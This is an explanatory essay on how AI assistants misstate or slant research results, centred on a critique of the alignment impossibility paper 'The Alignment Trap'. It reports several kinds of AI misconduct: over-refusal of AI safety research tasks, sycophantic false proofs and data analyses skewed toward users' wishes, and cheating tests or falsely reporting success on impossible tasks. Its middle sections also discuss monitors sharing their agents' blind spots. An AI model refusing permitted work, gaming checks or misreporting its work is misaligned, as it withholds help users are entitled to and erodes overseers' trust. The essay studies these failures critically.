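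An assistant might treat theorems the same way. When asked directly, it may correctly say that a theorem about all programs doesn't apply to one particular program. But if it is asked for a ten-page report on what the theorem means for a company's product, it may mention the restriction on page three and ignore it in the conclusion. The best models, though not all of the newest ones, did almost perfectly on beams and disks. This is encouraging, but anyone can calculate a beam's limit, while deciding whether a real AI system meets a theorem's assumptions often takes judgement.

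### Lost qualifications

A summary of a theorem can be false if it leaves out a few words. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. Without "for every program", this becomes the false claim that no algorithm can show that a program is safe.

Language models often broaden research findings when they summarise them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which came from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They looked for three changes that broaden a finding. If a paper reports that a drug helped 60 per cent of the patients in a trial, a summary might drop the number, change "helped" to "helps", or advise doctors to prescribe the drug. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the findings in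 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models did so least often. For a set of medical articles that experts had also summarised, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad claim as the experts' summaries.

Asking for accuracy backfired. When the prompt told models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad claim nearly doubled.

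These figures measure how claims are worded, not whether they are true. Some broad claims are justified, and 54 per cent of the original abstracts already contained one. The models are also old by now, and the newest dates from early 2025. But newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so the age of the results is no reason to assume the problem has gone away.

One possible cause is that models read unqualified statements more broadly than scientists do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek sentences such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and versions in the past tense or with "might". Laypeople took the unqualified sentences to apply more widely, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. The two models gave even higher ratings than the laypeople.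 A scientist who writes "verification is impossible" may expect colleagues to supply the missing conditions, but a model may take the sentence at face value and repeat it.

Rewording can also make a tentative claim sound certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models reword single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. One X-ray report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for what the radiologist saw, and a small Qwen model rewrote it as the definite cause. Depending on the model, an average of 30 to 49 per cent of rewordings changed how certain the claim sounded. When asked to rewrite a finding for a newspaper, two models changed the certainty about 75 per cent of the time. Most models raised the certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it.

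The changes can build up. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the medical sentences when it reworded them once, and of 40 per cent after five rewordings in a row. This matters when agents pass summaries to one another, since the last agent may never see the hedging in the original.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged these changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues compared its judgments with those of 129 people. The people often disagreed with one another, and the model's judgments were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were. Telling models to preserve the original level of certainty reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Making their output less random doesn't reliably help either. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad claims when they set randomness to zero, but Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word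 made sentences sound more certain.

Language models sometimes word wrong answers confidently. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had models answer about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages and include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm certain". GPT-4o got 15 per cent of its most strongly worded answers wrong, ranging from 11 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Mandarin. The rates for two Llama models were 39 and 49 per cent. In a separate experiment, people relied on strongly worded answers often enough to risk accepting many mistakes. The models date from 2024, and they might not have expressed a level of confidence if the prompt had not required it.

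People overstate findings too, so even a faithful summary can mislead. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a panel of models to score more than 10,000 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers against the evidence in the same papers. When the panel also saw comments from the papers' reviewers, 51 per cent of its scores moved towards "overstated" and 33 per cent the other way. Most of the shifts were small, but they suggest that a model reading a paper without such comments will miss some exaggeration. An assistant that accurately summarised the *PNAS Nexus* paper on agentic AI would repeat its claim that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable, which the paper's argument does not support.

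### Findings that models play down

The same rewording experiments also give evidence of understatement. If a model raises certainty at most twice as often as it lowers it, at least a third of those changes make a claim sound weaker. Such a change to a theorem would turn "no method can" into "methods may struggle to".

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested judgement more directly. They gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a type of cancer cell, and up to 16 results from related experiments. Experiments had already shown half the hypotheses to be true and half to be false. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would rate the true one higher about three times in four. But their stated probabilities were systematically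 too low, and by a standard measure of forecasting error they did no better than always answering "50 per cent".

Low estimates can be sensible, since most drugs do not affect most genes. That explains only part of the result, because telling the models to start from 50 per cent improved their estimates only modestly and made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. The models also changed their estimates more than single results justified. An assistant that estimates low and overreacts to single results might give too little credit to a well-established theorem and too much to a new preprint. The fault seems fixable, since a much smaller model did better than either after Igoe and colleagues trained it to state accurate probabilities.

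Some assistants have refused to help with AI safety research. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 declined 88 per cent of simulated tasks in this field and Opus 4.7 declined 33 per cent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A refusal does not misstate the research, but the user then has to learn about the theorem elsewhere.

None of these studies measures false balance, in which an assistant presents a proved theorem and a mistaken objection to it as equally respectable views. They also don't test whether models dismiss sound negative results. The evidence for overstatement is broader than the evidence for understatement, partly because researchers have looked for overstatement in more ways.

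### Proving whatever the user asks for

An assistant with no bias of its own can still be biased towards its user's views, which is called sycophancy. Mathematics is a good place to measure it because any proof of a false statement must be wrong. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 competitions to make 501 plausible but false theorems. In one case, competitors had to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered task was to prove that all its roots are real.

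GPT-5, the best of the 11 models, produced a "proof" for 28.5 per cent of the false theorems, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so for 70.1 per cent. Models did this more often when they could not solve the original problem. Among problems that required a written proof, GPT-5 "proved" 21 per cent of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47 per cent when it could not. This suggests that assistants may be especially prone to supporting false claims on research questions that neither they nor the user can settle.

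A small model, Qwen3-4B, accepted 55.5 per cent of the false theorems. When Petrov and colleagues asked it to prove the opposite of each one, it accepted 97.7 per cent of those statements too, so for more than half of the theorems it accepted both the theorem and its opposite. Telling it to check the statement first reduced its acceptance of false theorems to 43.7 per cent, and combining a warning with repeated self-checking reduced it to 32.1 per cent.

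The best models have improved a great deal since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, BrokenArXiv, in which models are told to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. A model gets no points for claiming a proof and one for proving a different statement without disclosing the change. It gets two for admitting that it has changed the statement or cannot prove it, and three for pointing out that the claim is false.

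| Model | Share of possible points, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8% |
| A model that always gave up | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.8% |

GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in its 168 answers to the August edition. It answered 77 times that the statement was false and 91 times that it could not prove the statement. The second answer gives the user less information than mathematicians already had, but it isn't misleading. Gemini 4 Argon and all the open-weight models would have scored better by giving up every time.

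An assistant could make a mistake similar to the one-point answer when arguing about alignment. It might try to defend "alignment is impossible" but add the assumption that the developer must guarantee good behaviour on every input, and its proof of that version could be flawless. A test like BrokenArXiv can catch this kind of switch when it starts from an exact statement, but "alignment is impossible" is too vague for a grader to compare with what the assistant proved.

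Sycophancy can also affect the analysis of data. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) created fictional price records for hospitals before and after a merger. They built in rises of 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and none in three others, for an average rise of about 4.2 per cent by the end of the period. They asked 14 models to analyse the records. Some prompts asked neutrally whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Others began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or stated the opposite aim.

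Across 2,160 runs, the models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often shifted the most towards the user's wish. When the user wanted to find no rise in prices, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported a much smaller rise from the same data. Allen and Peterson suspect that a capable model can find more ways to analyse the data and is better at guessing which answer the user wants.

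Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful analyst asked to "show" something may present a result favourably but should not change the estimate. They are replying to the possible objection that such a request is for the best case, as when a client instructs a lawyer. Their reply seems right, especially since a user who wants the truth may phrase the request carelessly. However, their experiment covers only one type of analysis, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

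Together, these studies suggest how an assistant could overstate a theorem to one user and dismiss it to another. Suppose a campaigner asks for help showing that Rice's theorem makes safe AI impossible, and a salesman asks for help showing that it is irrelevant to his company's safety checker. The assistant tells the campaigner that no program can decide for every program whether it is safe, and tells the salesman that engineers have proved important properties of real software. Both statements are true, so checking the replies sentence by sentence would reveal no mistakes. But the assistant has not told the campaigner that someone might still prove a particular system safe, or the salesman that a checker meant for all programs must sometimes be wrong or give no answer. None of the studies tested a case like this, so this is a prediction.

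### When nobody can mark the answer

Some developers hope to hand much of alignment research over to AI agents. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Their argument starts from what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. One of their examples is working out what a research paper implies. Proving a theorem is not a fuzzy task, since experts reliably agree on whether a proof is correct. An impossibility argument involves both kinds of task. A proof checker can settle whether the theorem is true, but not whether it supports a claim about real AI systems.

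Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can define exactly what a bus looks like, but people can tell whether there is one in a photograph. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. Experiments and new theories eventually corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their errors, because a developer who trusts a mistaken assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone notices.

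Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI mistakes could be harder to catch. One is that developers train models to produce work that people approve of. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers notice 90 of the obvious ones but only 10 of the subtle ones. If training removes exactly the errors that reviewers notice, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors remain. The model now makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers will miss most of those that remain.

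AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers therefore do not look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents may eventually produce arguments that people cannot follow, and more papers than anyone has time to read.

Their last reason concerns errors that many pieces of work share. Suppose ten AI reviewers each examine an impossibility argument and find it sound, and each verdict triples the odds that it is. If the verdicts are independent, together they multiply the odds by

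3¹⁰ = 59,049.

An argument that started with odds of 1 to 1,000 now has odds of about 59 to 1, or a probability of 98 per cent. But if the reviewers are copies of one model and would all make the same error, the other nine verdicts add nothing to the first. The odds rise only by a factor of 3, to 3 to 1,000, and the argument is still almost certainly wrong. Intermediate cases are closer to the second figure than one might expect. With a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts, ten count as about 1.8 independent ones, by the same formula as for similar test prompts, and multiply the odds by about 7. The same arithmetic applies to ten reviews that dismiss a theorem.

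Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how models behave. They add that some connections between pieces of research will be unknown. No simple correction will then give the right answer, even if every paper reports its own results accurately.

Most of this is reasoning about what could happen, and the paper has no experiment comparing how easily reviewers catch human and AI mistakes. Some evidence supports the point about shared errors. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models write four answers to each false theorem and pick the best. The share of false proofs fell by only 5 and 8 percentage points, because the models often chose a false proof over an honest answer they had also written.

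### Reporting success at an impossible task

A user who asks an assistant to refute a sound theorem is giving it an impossible task. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures on how models handle impossible tasks, both from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. By default, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of its attempts at impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished an impossible task in 29 per cent of samples.

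The tests measured different things, so their figures do not show which model is more honest. Anthropic's test counted attempts to get around the checks, and the rate fell to 12.5 per cent when the model was told not to try. The GPT-5.5 figure, up sharply from 7 per cent for GPT-5.4, comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose work OpenAI included in the system card.

Later reports show that the problem continued. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. One of OpenAI's examples was inventing research results. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 also cheated in peralice's small experiment.

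The rates of 1 in 400 and 29 per cent differ mostly because the tasks differ. An assistant can usually complete an ordinary coding job honestly, but it can never do so with an impossible one, so a low rate of misreporting in everyday use is weak evidence about what an assistant will do when asked to prove something false or refute something true.

Cheating also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. The evaluator METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

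### Where automated research already works

AI agents have done well at alignment research when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of small language models, including sycophancy, deception and concealing uncertainty. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a model, and spent up to two days testing them on public benchmarks.

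For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

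The agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden data. Some cheating could have gone unnoticed, because the code was checked before each run by another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which may share the agents' blind spots.

This success does not refute the warning from Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite that warning, and they chose these ten faults partly because they could use benchmarks, rather than human opinion, to judge whether a method worked. Together, the two papers suggest trusting an assistant more to check an impossibility proof than to decide what follows from it, because no benchmark can show whether a theorem about all possible programs should worry a particular company.

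### Whose interest the answer serves

The companies that build the leading assistants would lose business if people came to believe that AI could never be made safe, so they could gain from an assistant that plays down impossibility arguments. A developer that presents itself as unusually careful might instead gain from one that exaggerates the dangers. Some critics also sell books or raise money on the claim that alignment is impossible. Anthropic employs or funds two of the three people who wrote the study of automated researchers, which tests Anthropic's own model. This is a reason for outsiders to repeat the work, which they can do because the code and benchmarks are public, but it does not show that the results are wrong.

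A model could also have goals that its developer would want to remove. It would then gain by persuading people that models like it are safe, and it might gain just as much by persuading them that safety checks are pointless because no check can be perfect. Bowkis and colleagues deliberately set this possibility aside, and their argument does not depend on it.

Researchers have measured something narrower. Dekoninck and colleagues cite findings that AI judges can favour their own answers when they grade proofs. This bias seems to matter less when the judge has a simple question to answer. On BrokenArXiv, a judge only has to recognise whether an answer claims to prove the statement, changes it, rejects it or gives up. Three other judges agreed with the original one on at least 96.9 per cent of answers.

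None of these studies tests whether an assistant slants its account of alignment research in favour of its developer, so that remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it without much difficulty by giving assistants from several companies the same argument that a product is unsafe, changing only the name of the company that makes the product, and checking whether each assistant favours its own developer.

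## How should an AI assistant evaluate an impossibility claim?

An assistant that reads an abstract and goes straight to a verdict may simply repeat the paper's mistakes or its user's opinion. It is less likely to do so if it works through these steps in order:

1. Restate the theorem in full, with every "for all" and "there exists".
2. Check the proof.
3. Compare each technical definition with the ordinary word it borrows.
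4. Ask which of the theorem's assumptions hold for the AI system in question.
5. Try the same argument on something that people already know how to do.
6. Find the weakest relaxation that escapes the theorem, and what it costs.
7. State what the theorem still shows after all this.

Restating comes first because a loose statement, such as Rice's theorem without "for every program", spoils every later check.

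*The Alignment Trap*, which Jasper Yao posted in June 2025, is a good test case because it mixes sound mathematics with serious errors. It presents five "pillars of impossibility", each meant to show on its own that alignment is impossible. The boldest is the claim that safe policies have measure zero.

### What measure zero means

A set has measure zero if it takes up none of the length, area or volume of the space around it. For example, a line across a page has no area, so an infinitely sharp dart thrown at the page at random has a probability of exactly zero of hitting the line, even though the line contains infinitely many points.

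A neural network with a million parameters corresponds to one point in a million-dimensional space. Yao argues that the safe networks take up no volume in this space, so finding one by sampling would take around 2^1,000,000 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

However, people often reach targets of measure zero on purpose. Suppose a model can output only three tokens: "yes", "no" and "maybe". Its three probabilities add up to 1, so every set of probabilities is a point in a triangle. The models that never output "maybe" lie along one edge of the triangle, and an edge has no area. A developer can put a model on that edge with a line of code that sets the probability of "maybe" to zero.

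The result also changes if the developer accepts a "maybe" up to 1 per cent of the time, because the acceptable models then fill a strip covering about 2 per cent of the triangle. With 1,000 possible tokens instead of three, and the same tolerance for one of them, the acceptable models cover more than 99.99 per cent of the space.

### Restating the theorem and checking its proof

The paper's summary for general readers makes the result depend on a safety rule that the model cannot learn from its training data, but the theorem has no such condition. According to the theorem, for every ReLU network design, the parameter settings that make the network "robustly safe" have measure zero. A network is robustly safe if it never produces a catastrophic output, even when its input changes by a small distance ε.

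A very small network refutes this. Suppose it controls a heater. It reads a number x between 0 and 1, which measures how cold the room is, and sets the power to

max(0, wx) + b.

Power above 1 starts a fire. If w is between 0 and 0.5 and b is between 0 and 0.4, the power is at most 0.9, and changing x by up to 0.1 cannot raise it above 0.95. These settings form a rectangle with an area of 0.2, so the set of safe settings does not have measure zero.

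The proof must therefore contain a mistake. It defines a safety margin for each network that changes continuously with the parameters, and counts a network as safe if the margin is at least ε. The mistake is the claim that some tiny change to any safe network will push its margin below ε. This can happen if the margin is exactly ε. But if the margin is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, continuity implies that all sufficiently small changes leave the network safe. The network is then inside a ball of safe networks, which has positive volume.

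Even if every safe network had unsafe neighbours, the conclusion would not follow. Every irrational number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, yet the fractions have measure zero, so the irrational numbers make up the whole length of the line.

An assistant could stop here if it only had to judge this theorem. But someone might repair the theorem by adding assumptions, and the remaining steps show whether a repaired version would matter.

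### Definitions and assumptions

Yao uses ε for two different quantities. In one definition, ε is the share of inputs on which a network may act unsafely, so a larger ε makes the requirement easier to meet. In the definition of robust safety, ε is the distance by which an input may change, so a larger ε makes the requirement harder to meet. A reader who misses the switch could think the theorem shows that tolerating a few failures would not help.

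The proof's margin measures the distance to the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, whichever side the network is on, so it also doesn't quite match the meaning of "safe". A heater controller that always starts a fire would count as safe under the proof because it never crosses that boundary.

The theorem assumes that parameters have unlimited precision, but computers store them with a limited number of digits. A 16-bit parameter has at most 65,536 possible values, so there are only finitely many networks of any given size. Every finite set has measure zero in a continuous space, so the set of all networks that a computer can store has measure zero, and so does the set of all dangerous ones.

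Another theorem in the paper states that training will almost never reach the safe set. Its proof assumes that the safe set is even thinner than measure zero requires. This matters because a set of measure zero can still be impossible to avoid. For example, a line across a page has no area, but every path from top to bottom crosses it. The proof also assumes that training paths avoid such thin sets, which is nearly what the theorem is supposed to prove.

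Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error fastest, rather than at random. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its error is a² + b². The only perfect setting is (0, 0). With a suitable step size, gradient descent subtracts a from a and b from b, so it reaches that setting in one step from any starting point. Real training is much messier, but this example shows that a very small target can be easy to reach when reducing the error leads towards it.

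### Trying the argument on a calculator

Another of the paper's theorems is based on the number of behaviours a network could learn. If there are N and only one is safe, the safe fraction is 1/N, and N is astronomically large.

The same is true of a calculator that adds two single digits. It must handle 100 sums, and if each answer can be any number from 0 to 18, there are 19^100, or about 10^128, ways to fill in the answers. Only one is correct, yet calculators that add correctly are cheap. The count shows that nobody should look for a correct calculator by guessing, but it is irrelevant to people who can design one or who can tell from each wrong answer what to fix. With AI, the difficult question is whether developers can recognise a wrong answer, and the count does not help answer it.

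Yao's main philosophical argument has a similar weakness. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list every rule for behaving well. Yao argues that teaching a rule requires examples covering all its boundaries, and that producing those examples would require the same list. But networks have learned to recognise cats they never saw in training, even though nobody can list every rule for recognising a cat. People can therefore teach a rule well without first writing it down. The networks still make mistakes, so the example does not refute the claim that perfect safety is out of reach.

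### The weakest relaxation and its cost

The obvious way to relax the measure-zero claim is to accept a small rate of failure, and the paper contains evidence that this works. In an experiment with 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 0.01 without any training. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but random sampling should find no members of a set with measure zero.

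Yao tries to rule out this relaxation with another theorem, claiming that if the perfectly safe policies have measure zero, so do the policies that meet any looser standard. The proof assumes that every policy that meets a looser standard also meets a stricter one. This is backwards, like assuming that everyone under two metres tall is also under one and a half.

The relaxation allows some risk, and a hazard probability of 0.01 would be far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe. Yao calculates that even a system with an error rate of one in a billion would fail every 11.6 days if it made 1,000 decisions a second. People would need to achieve much lower error rates, limit how often the system can act, or make sure that one failure cannot cause a disaster. It is an open question whether they can do so for advanced AI, and this is a much better question to study than whether safe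 policies have any volume.

### The complexity claim

The paper's claim about verification is much stronger. Yao proves that deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if a single counterexample is enough to show quickly that the answer is "no", and it is coNP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

The proof takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a policy that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely otherwise. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for every combination of values. Deciding whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem, so a fast safety checker for all policies would also solve that problem quickly. The argument is sound but not very surprising, since Katz, Barrett and colleagues had proved a similar result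 for ReLU networks in 2017.

According to the abstract, this holds "even for non-zero error tolerances". With m variables, the proof covers only tolerances below 1 in 2^m, the smallest nonzero failure rate a policy can have. Yao thinks high-stakes uses need a tolerance of about one in a billion, and argues that this falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But the region shrinks as systems become more complex. It includes one in a billion only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can then test every combination, because there are at most 537 million. With 100 variables, the proof covers only tolerances below about 8 in 10^31.

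Deciding exactly whether a failure rate is above or below some larger limit can still be hard. But enough random tests without a failure would be good evidence, by the rule of three, that the rate is low. Such tests would not protect against an attacker who searches for inputs that cause failures.

In a related defence of worst-case analysis, Yao argues that a capable AI with the wrong goals would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so good average behaviour would be little reassurance. This is a good reason to care about rare inputs, but the worst case in the complexity theorem is a system that is exceptionally hard to check, not an unusual input to an ordinary system. Developers can choose to build systems that are easier to check, though these would be somewhat less capable.

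### Saying what remains

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends pairing each claim the evidence supports with the stronger claim it does not support. This suits impossibility results well because the assistant must state exactly where a conclusion would go too far. Below are the pairs for four parts of *The Alignment Trap*.

| Subject | What the argument supports | What it does not support |
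|---|---|---|
| Measure zero | Nothing as stated, because the theorem is false | Nobody can find a safe network |
| Complexity | No fast method can verify perfect safety for every network, if coNP-complete problems have no fast solution | Nobody can verify the network that a company is building |
| Finite tests | For any finite set of tests, some unsafe system could pass them all | A system that passes is probably unsafe |
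| Rare disasters | A system needs a great deal of real-world data to see even one example of a very rare disaster | Nobody can prepare a system for such a disaster |

The last gap is easy to see in aviation, where pilots practise engine failures in simulators instead of waiting for real ones.

If a claim goes beyond its evidence, Li suggests collecting more evidence, weakening the claim, narrowing its scope or stating it with less certainty. For example, "AI safety cannot be verified" could become "no known fast method verifies perfect safety for every network". The narrower claim is less exciting, but a researcher could defend it to an expert.

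### What a machine-checked proof settles

Checking the proof used to be the slowest part of evaluating an impossibility claim. AI systems now prove major theorems and write the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, a reader can skip the argument and examine only the definitions and the final statement. Lean would have rejected the faulty step in the measure-zero proof and exposed the condition missing from the reward-hacking theorem that researchers later corrected.

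The kernel can also have bugs. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes several that developers fixed in 2026. An OpenAI model helped find one of them. AI testing found three more, and an OpenAI agent used one of these to prove a contradiction in two ways. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a bug like this could make the kernel accept a false theorem. Checking the proof with a second, independently written checker makes that much less likely.

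The larger limit is that Lean checks only whether the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) handles this well by using Lean for its theorems and separately listing the assumptions that somebody needs to confirm before applying them to a deployed system, for example that the monitoring software catches every relevant operation.

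*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) is less careful, and errs towards optimism. It gives a Lean proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem and presents this as a foundation for AI alignment "with mathematical guarantees". But an agent that consistently prefers catastrophes also satisfies the theorem's axioms.

A pessimistic theorem could gain false authority in the same way. Yao reported in 2025 that a Lean version of his main theorems was in progress. Unless its kernel had a bug, Lean could not accept a proof of the measure-zero theorem as stated. It could well accept a proof that training never reaches the safe set, because the proof would assume as an axiom that training avoids sets of that kind. Lean's check would be correct, but it would not show that real training satisfies the axiom.

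Proofs are becoming easy to check, but deciding whether a proof's definition of "safe" matches what people mean by the word still takes judgement. An assistant should report the two separately. "The proof is correct, but I doubt that its second assumption holds for this product" is much more useful than "the paper is about 60 per cent convincing".

### How far to change one's mind

Suppose an assistant puts the probability that nobody can make advanced AI adequately safe at 0.20, and then reads a new impossibility theorem. It judges that the theorem is sound with probability 0.95. If it is sound, the assistant gives a probability of 0.1 that it applies to real systems. If it also applies, the probability that it settles the matter is 0.5, since there may be another route to safety. The chance that all three hold is

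0.95 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0475.

If they do, the probability of impossibility becomes 1. If not, suppose that it stays at 0.20. The new estimate is

0.0475 + 0.9525 × 0.20 = 0.238,

or about 0.24. The table shows how this changes with the first two judgements.

| Situation | Sound | Applies | Settles the matter | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Lean accepts the proof | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
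| The assumptions fit real systems much better | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Someone finds a counterexample | 0 | – | – | 0.20 |

Once a proof is probably correct, checking it further hardly changes the estimate, so an assistant with an hour left should spend it checking whether the theorem applies. The same method works for a theorem showing that safe AI is possible. With the same three probabilities, it would lower the estimate from 0.20 to about 0.19.

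Such numbers can mislead. The 0.1 is a guess, and anything from 0.02 to 0.3 might be just as reasonable, which gives estimates from 0.21 to 0.31. An assistant may also count the same theorem twice if the people who supplied the 0.20 already knew about it. Someone who wants to dismiss a theorem can split "it applies" into five conditions and give each a modest-sounding probability of 0.6, which multiplies out to less than 0.08. The conditions often hold or fail together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent exaggerates the doubt.

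Treating related arguments as independent causes the opposite error. Yao calls his five proofs independent, but they are connected. For example, one of the statistical theorems assumes that safe policies have measure zero, so it loses much of its support if the geometric theorem fails. Five independent theorems with the probabilities above would raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.37. But if all five apply only when people need *perfect* safety, they apply together or not at all, and the estimate rises only to 0.28.

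### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidelines relevant to this question. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic had replaced its 2023 list of principles for Claude with a new constitution. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones, disagree with experts when it has good reason, and avoid being deliberately vague. An assistant that followed this guidance would tell a user when it had good reason to think a famous researcher's proof was wrong, instead of saying only that experts disagree.

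OpenAI (2025) ranks outcomes in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, an assistant that hedges about a theorem it has good reason to accept gives a worse answer than it could. OpenAI also tells its models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does, and to use words instead of percentages unless someone asks for numbers.

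It also says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only explicit instructions can override. An assistant could therefore write a speech claiming that alignment is impossible if a user asked for one, but it should not change its assessment because the user seems to hope for that answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Since alignment has been proved impossible, what should governments do?" contains such a premise.

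Models do not always follow their developers' guidelines. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the Model Spec was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Spec, so they do not measure how well calibrated the models are about research.

### Blind checks

Models tend to favor the answer a user seems to want, so the simplest check is to ask again with the opposite framing. A user might begin one request with "I want to show that *The Alignment Trap* proves alignment impossible" and another, in a new conversation, with "I want to show that *The Alignment Trap* is worthless". Both answers should report the heater counterexample and credit the complexity proof. If one omits the counterexample and the other omits the credit, the assistant is probably following the framing, and the user should trust neither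 answer.

Other checks hide information that could bias the assistant. A user can remove the title, the author's name and the abstract, and ask what the theorem alone implies. Replacing the word "safe" with "blue" throughout a proof also helps, because the claim that blue networks have measure zero is less alarming than the same claim about safe networks. The user can also give the assistant a proof with a known error to see whether it notices.

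A model may make the same mistake under every framing, so consistent answers are not proof of accuracy. Anyone making an important decision should also consult a different company's model and a human expert, without showing either the first answer.

### Three answers to a policymaker

Suppose a policymaker asks an assistant whether alignment has been proved impossible. One bad answer would be:

> Yes. Researchers have proved that safe AI systems have measure zero and that no program can verify safety. No research or regulation can make advanced AI safe.

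The measure-zero theorem is false, and the claim about verification leaves out "for every possible system". Even with those words restored, the last sentence would not follow. An answer can also err the other way:

> No. Those proofs are about perfect safety in abstract models, and engineers work around such limits all the time. You can ignore the proofs when you regulate real products.

The first word is right, but engineers work around these limits by accepting costs, such as a checker that rejects some good programs. A policymaker who ignored the theorems might believe a company that claimed to have a checker without any such costs. A better answer is nearly as short:

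> Researchers have proved that no single method can correctly judge the safety of every possible AI system, and that passing a limited set of tests cannot rule out every failure. These results don't rule out building safe AI or establishing that a particular system is safe, but nobody yet knows how to establish that for the most capable models. I would be suspicious of anyone who promises a guarantee, and I would ask which failures their evidence covers. Theorems can't settle how much risk to accept, so people have to decide that.

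This answer contains no percentages because the policymaker did not ask for any. If she asks for them, the assistant can give a range and say which assumption affects it most.
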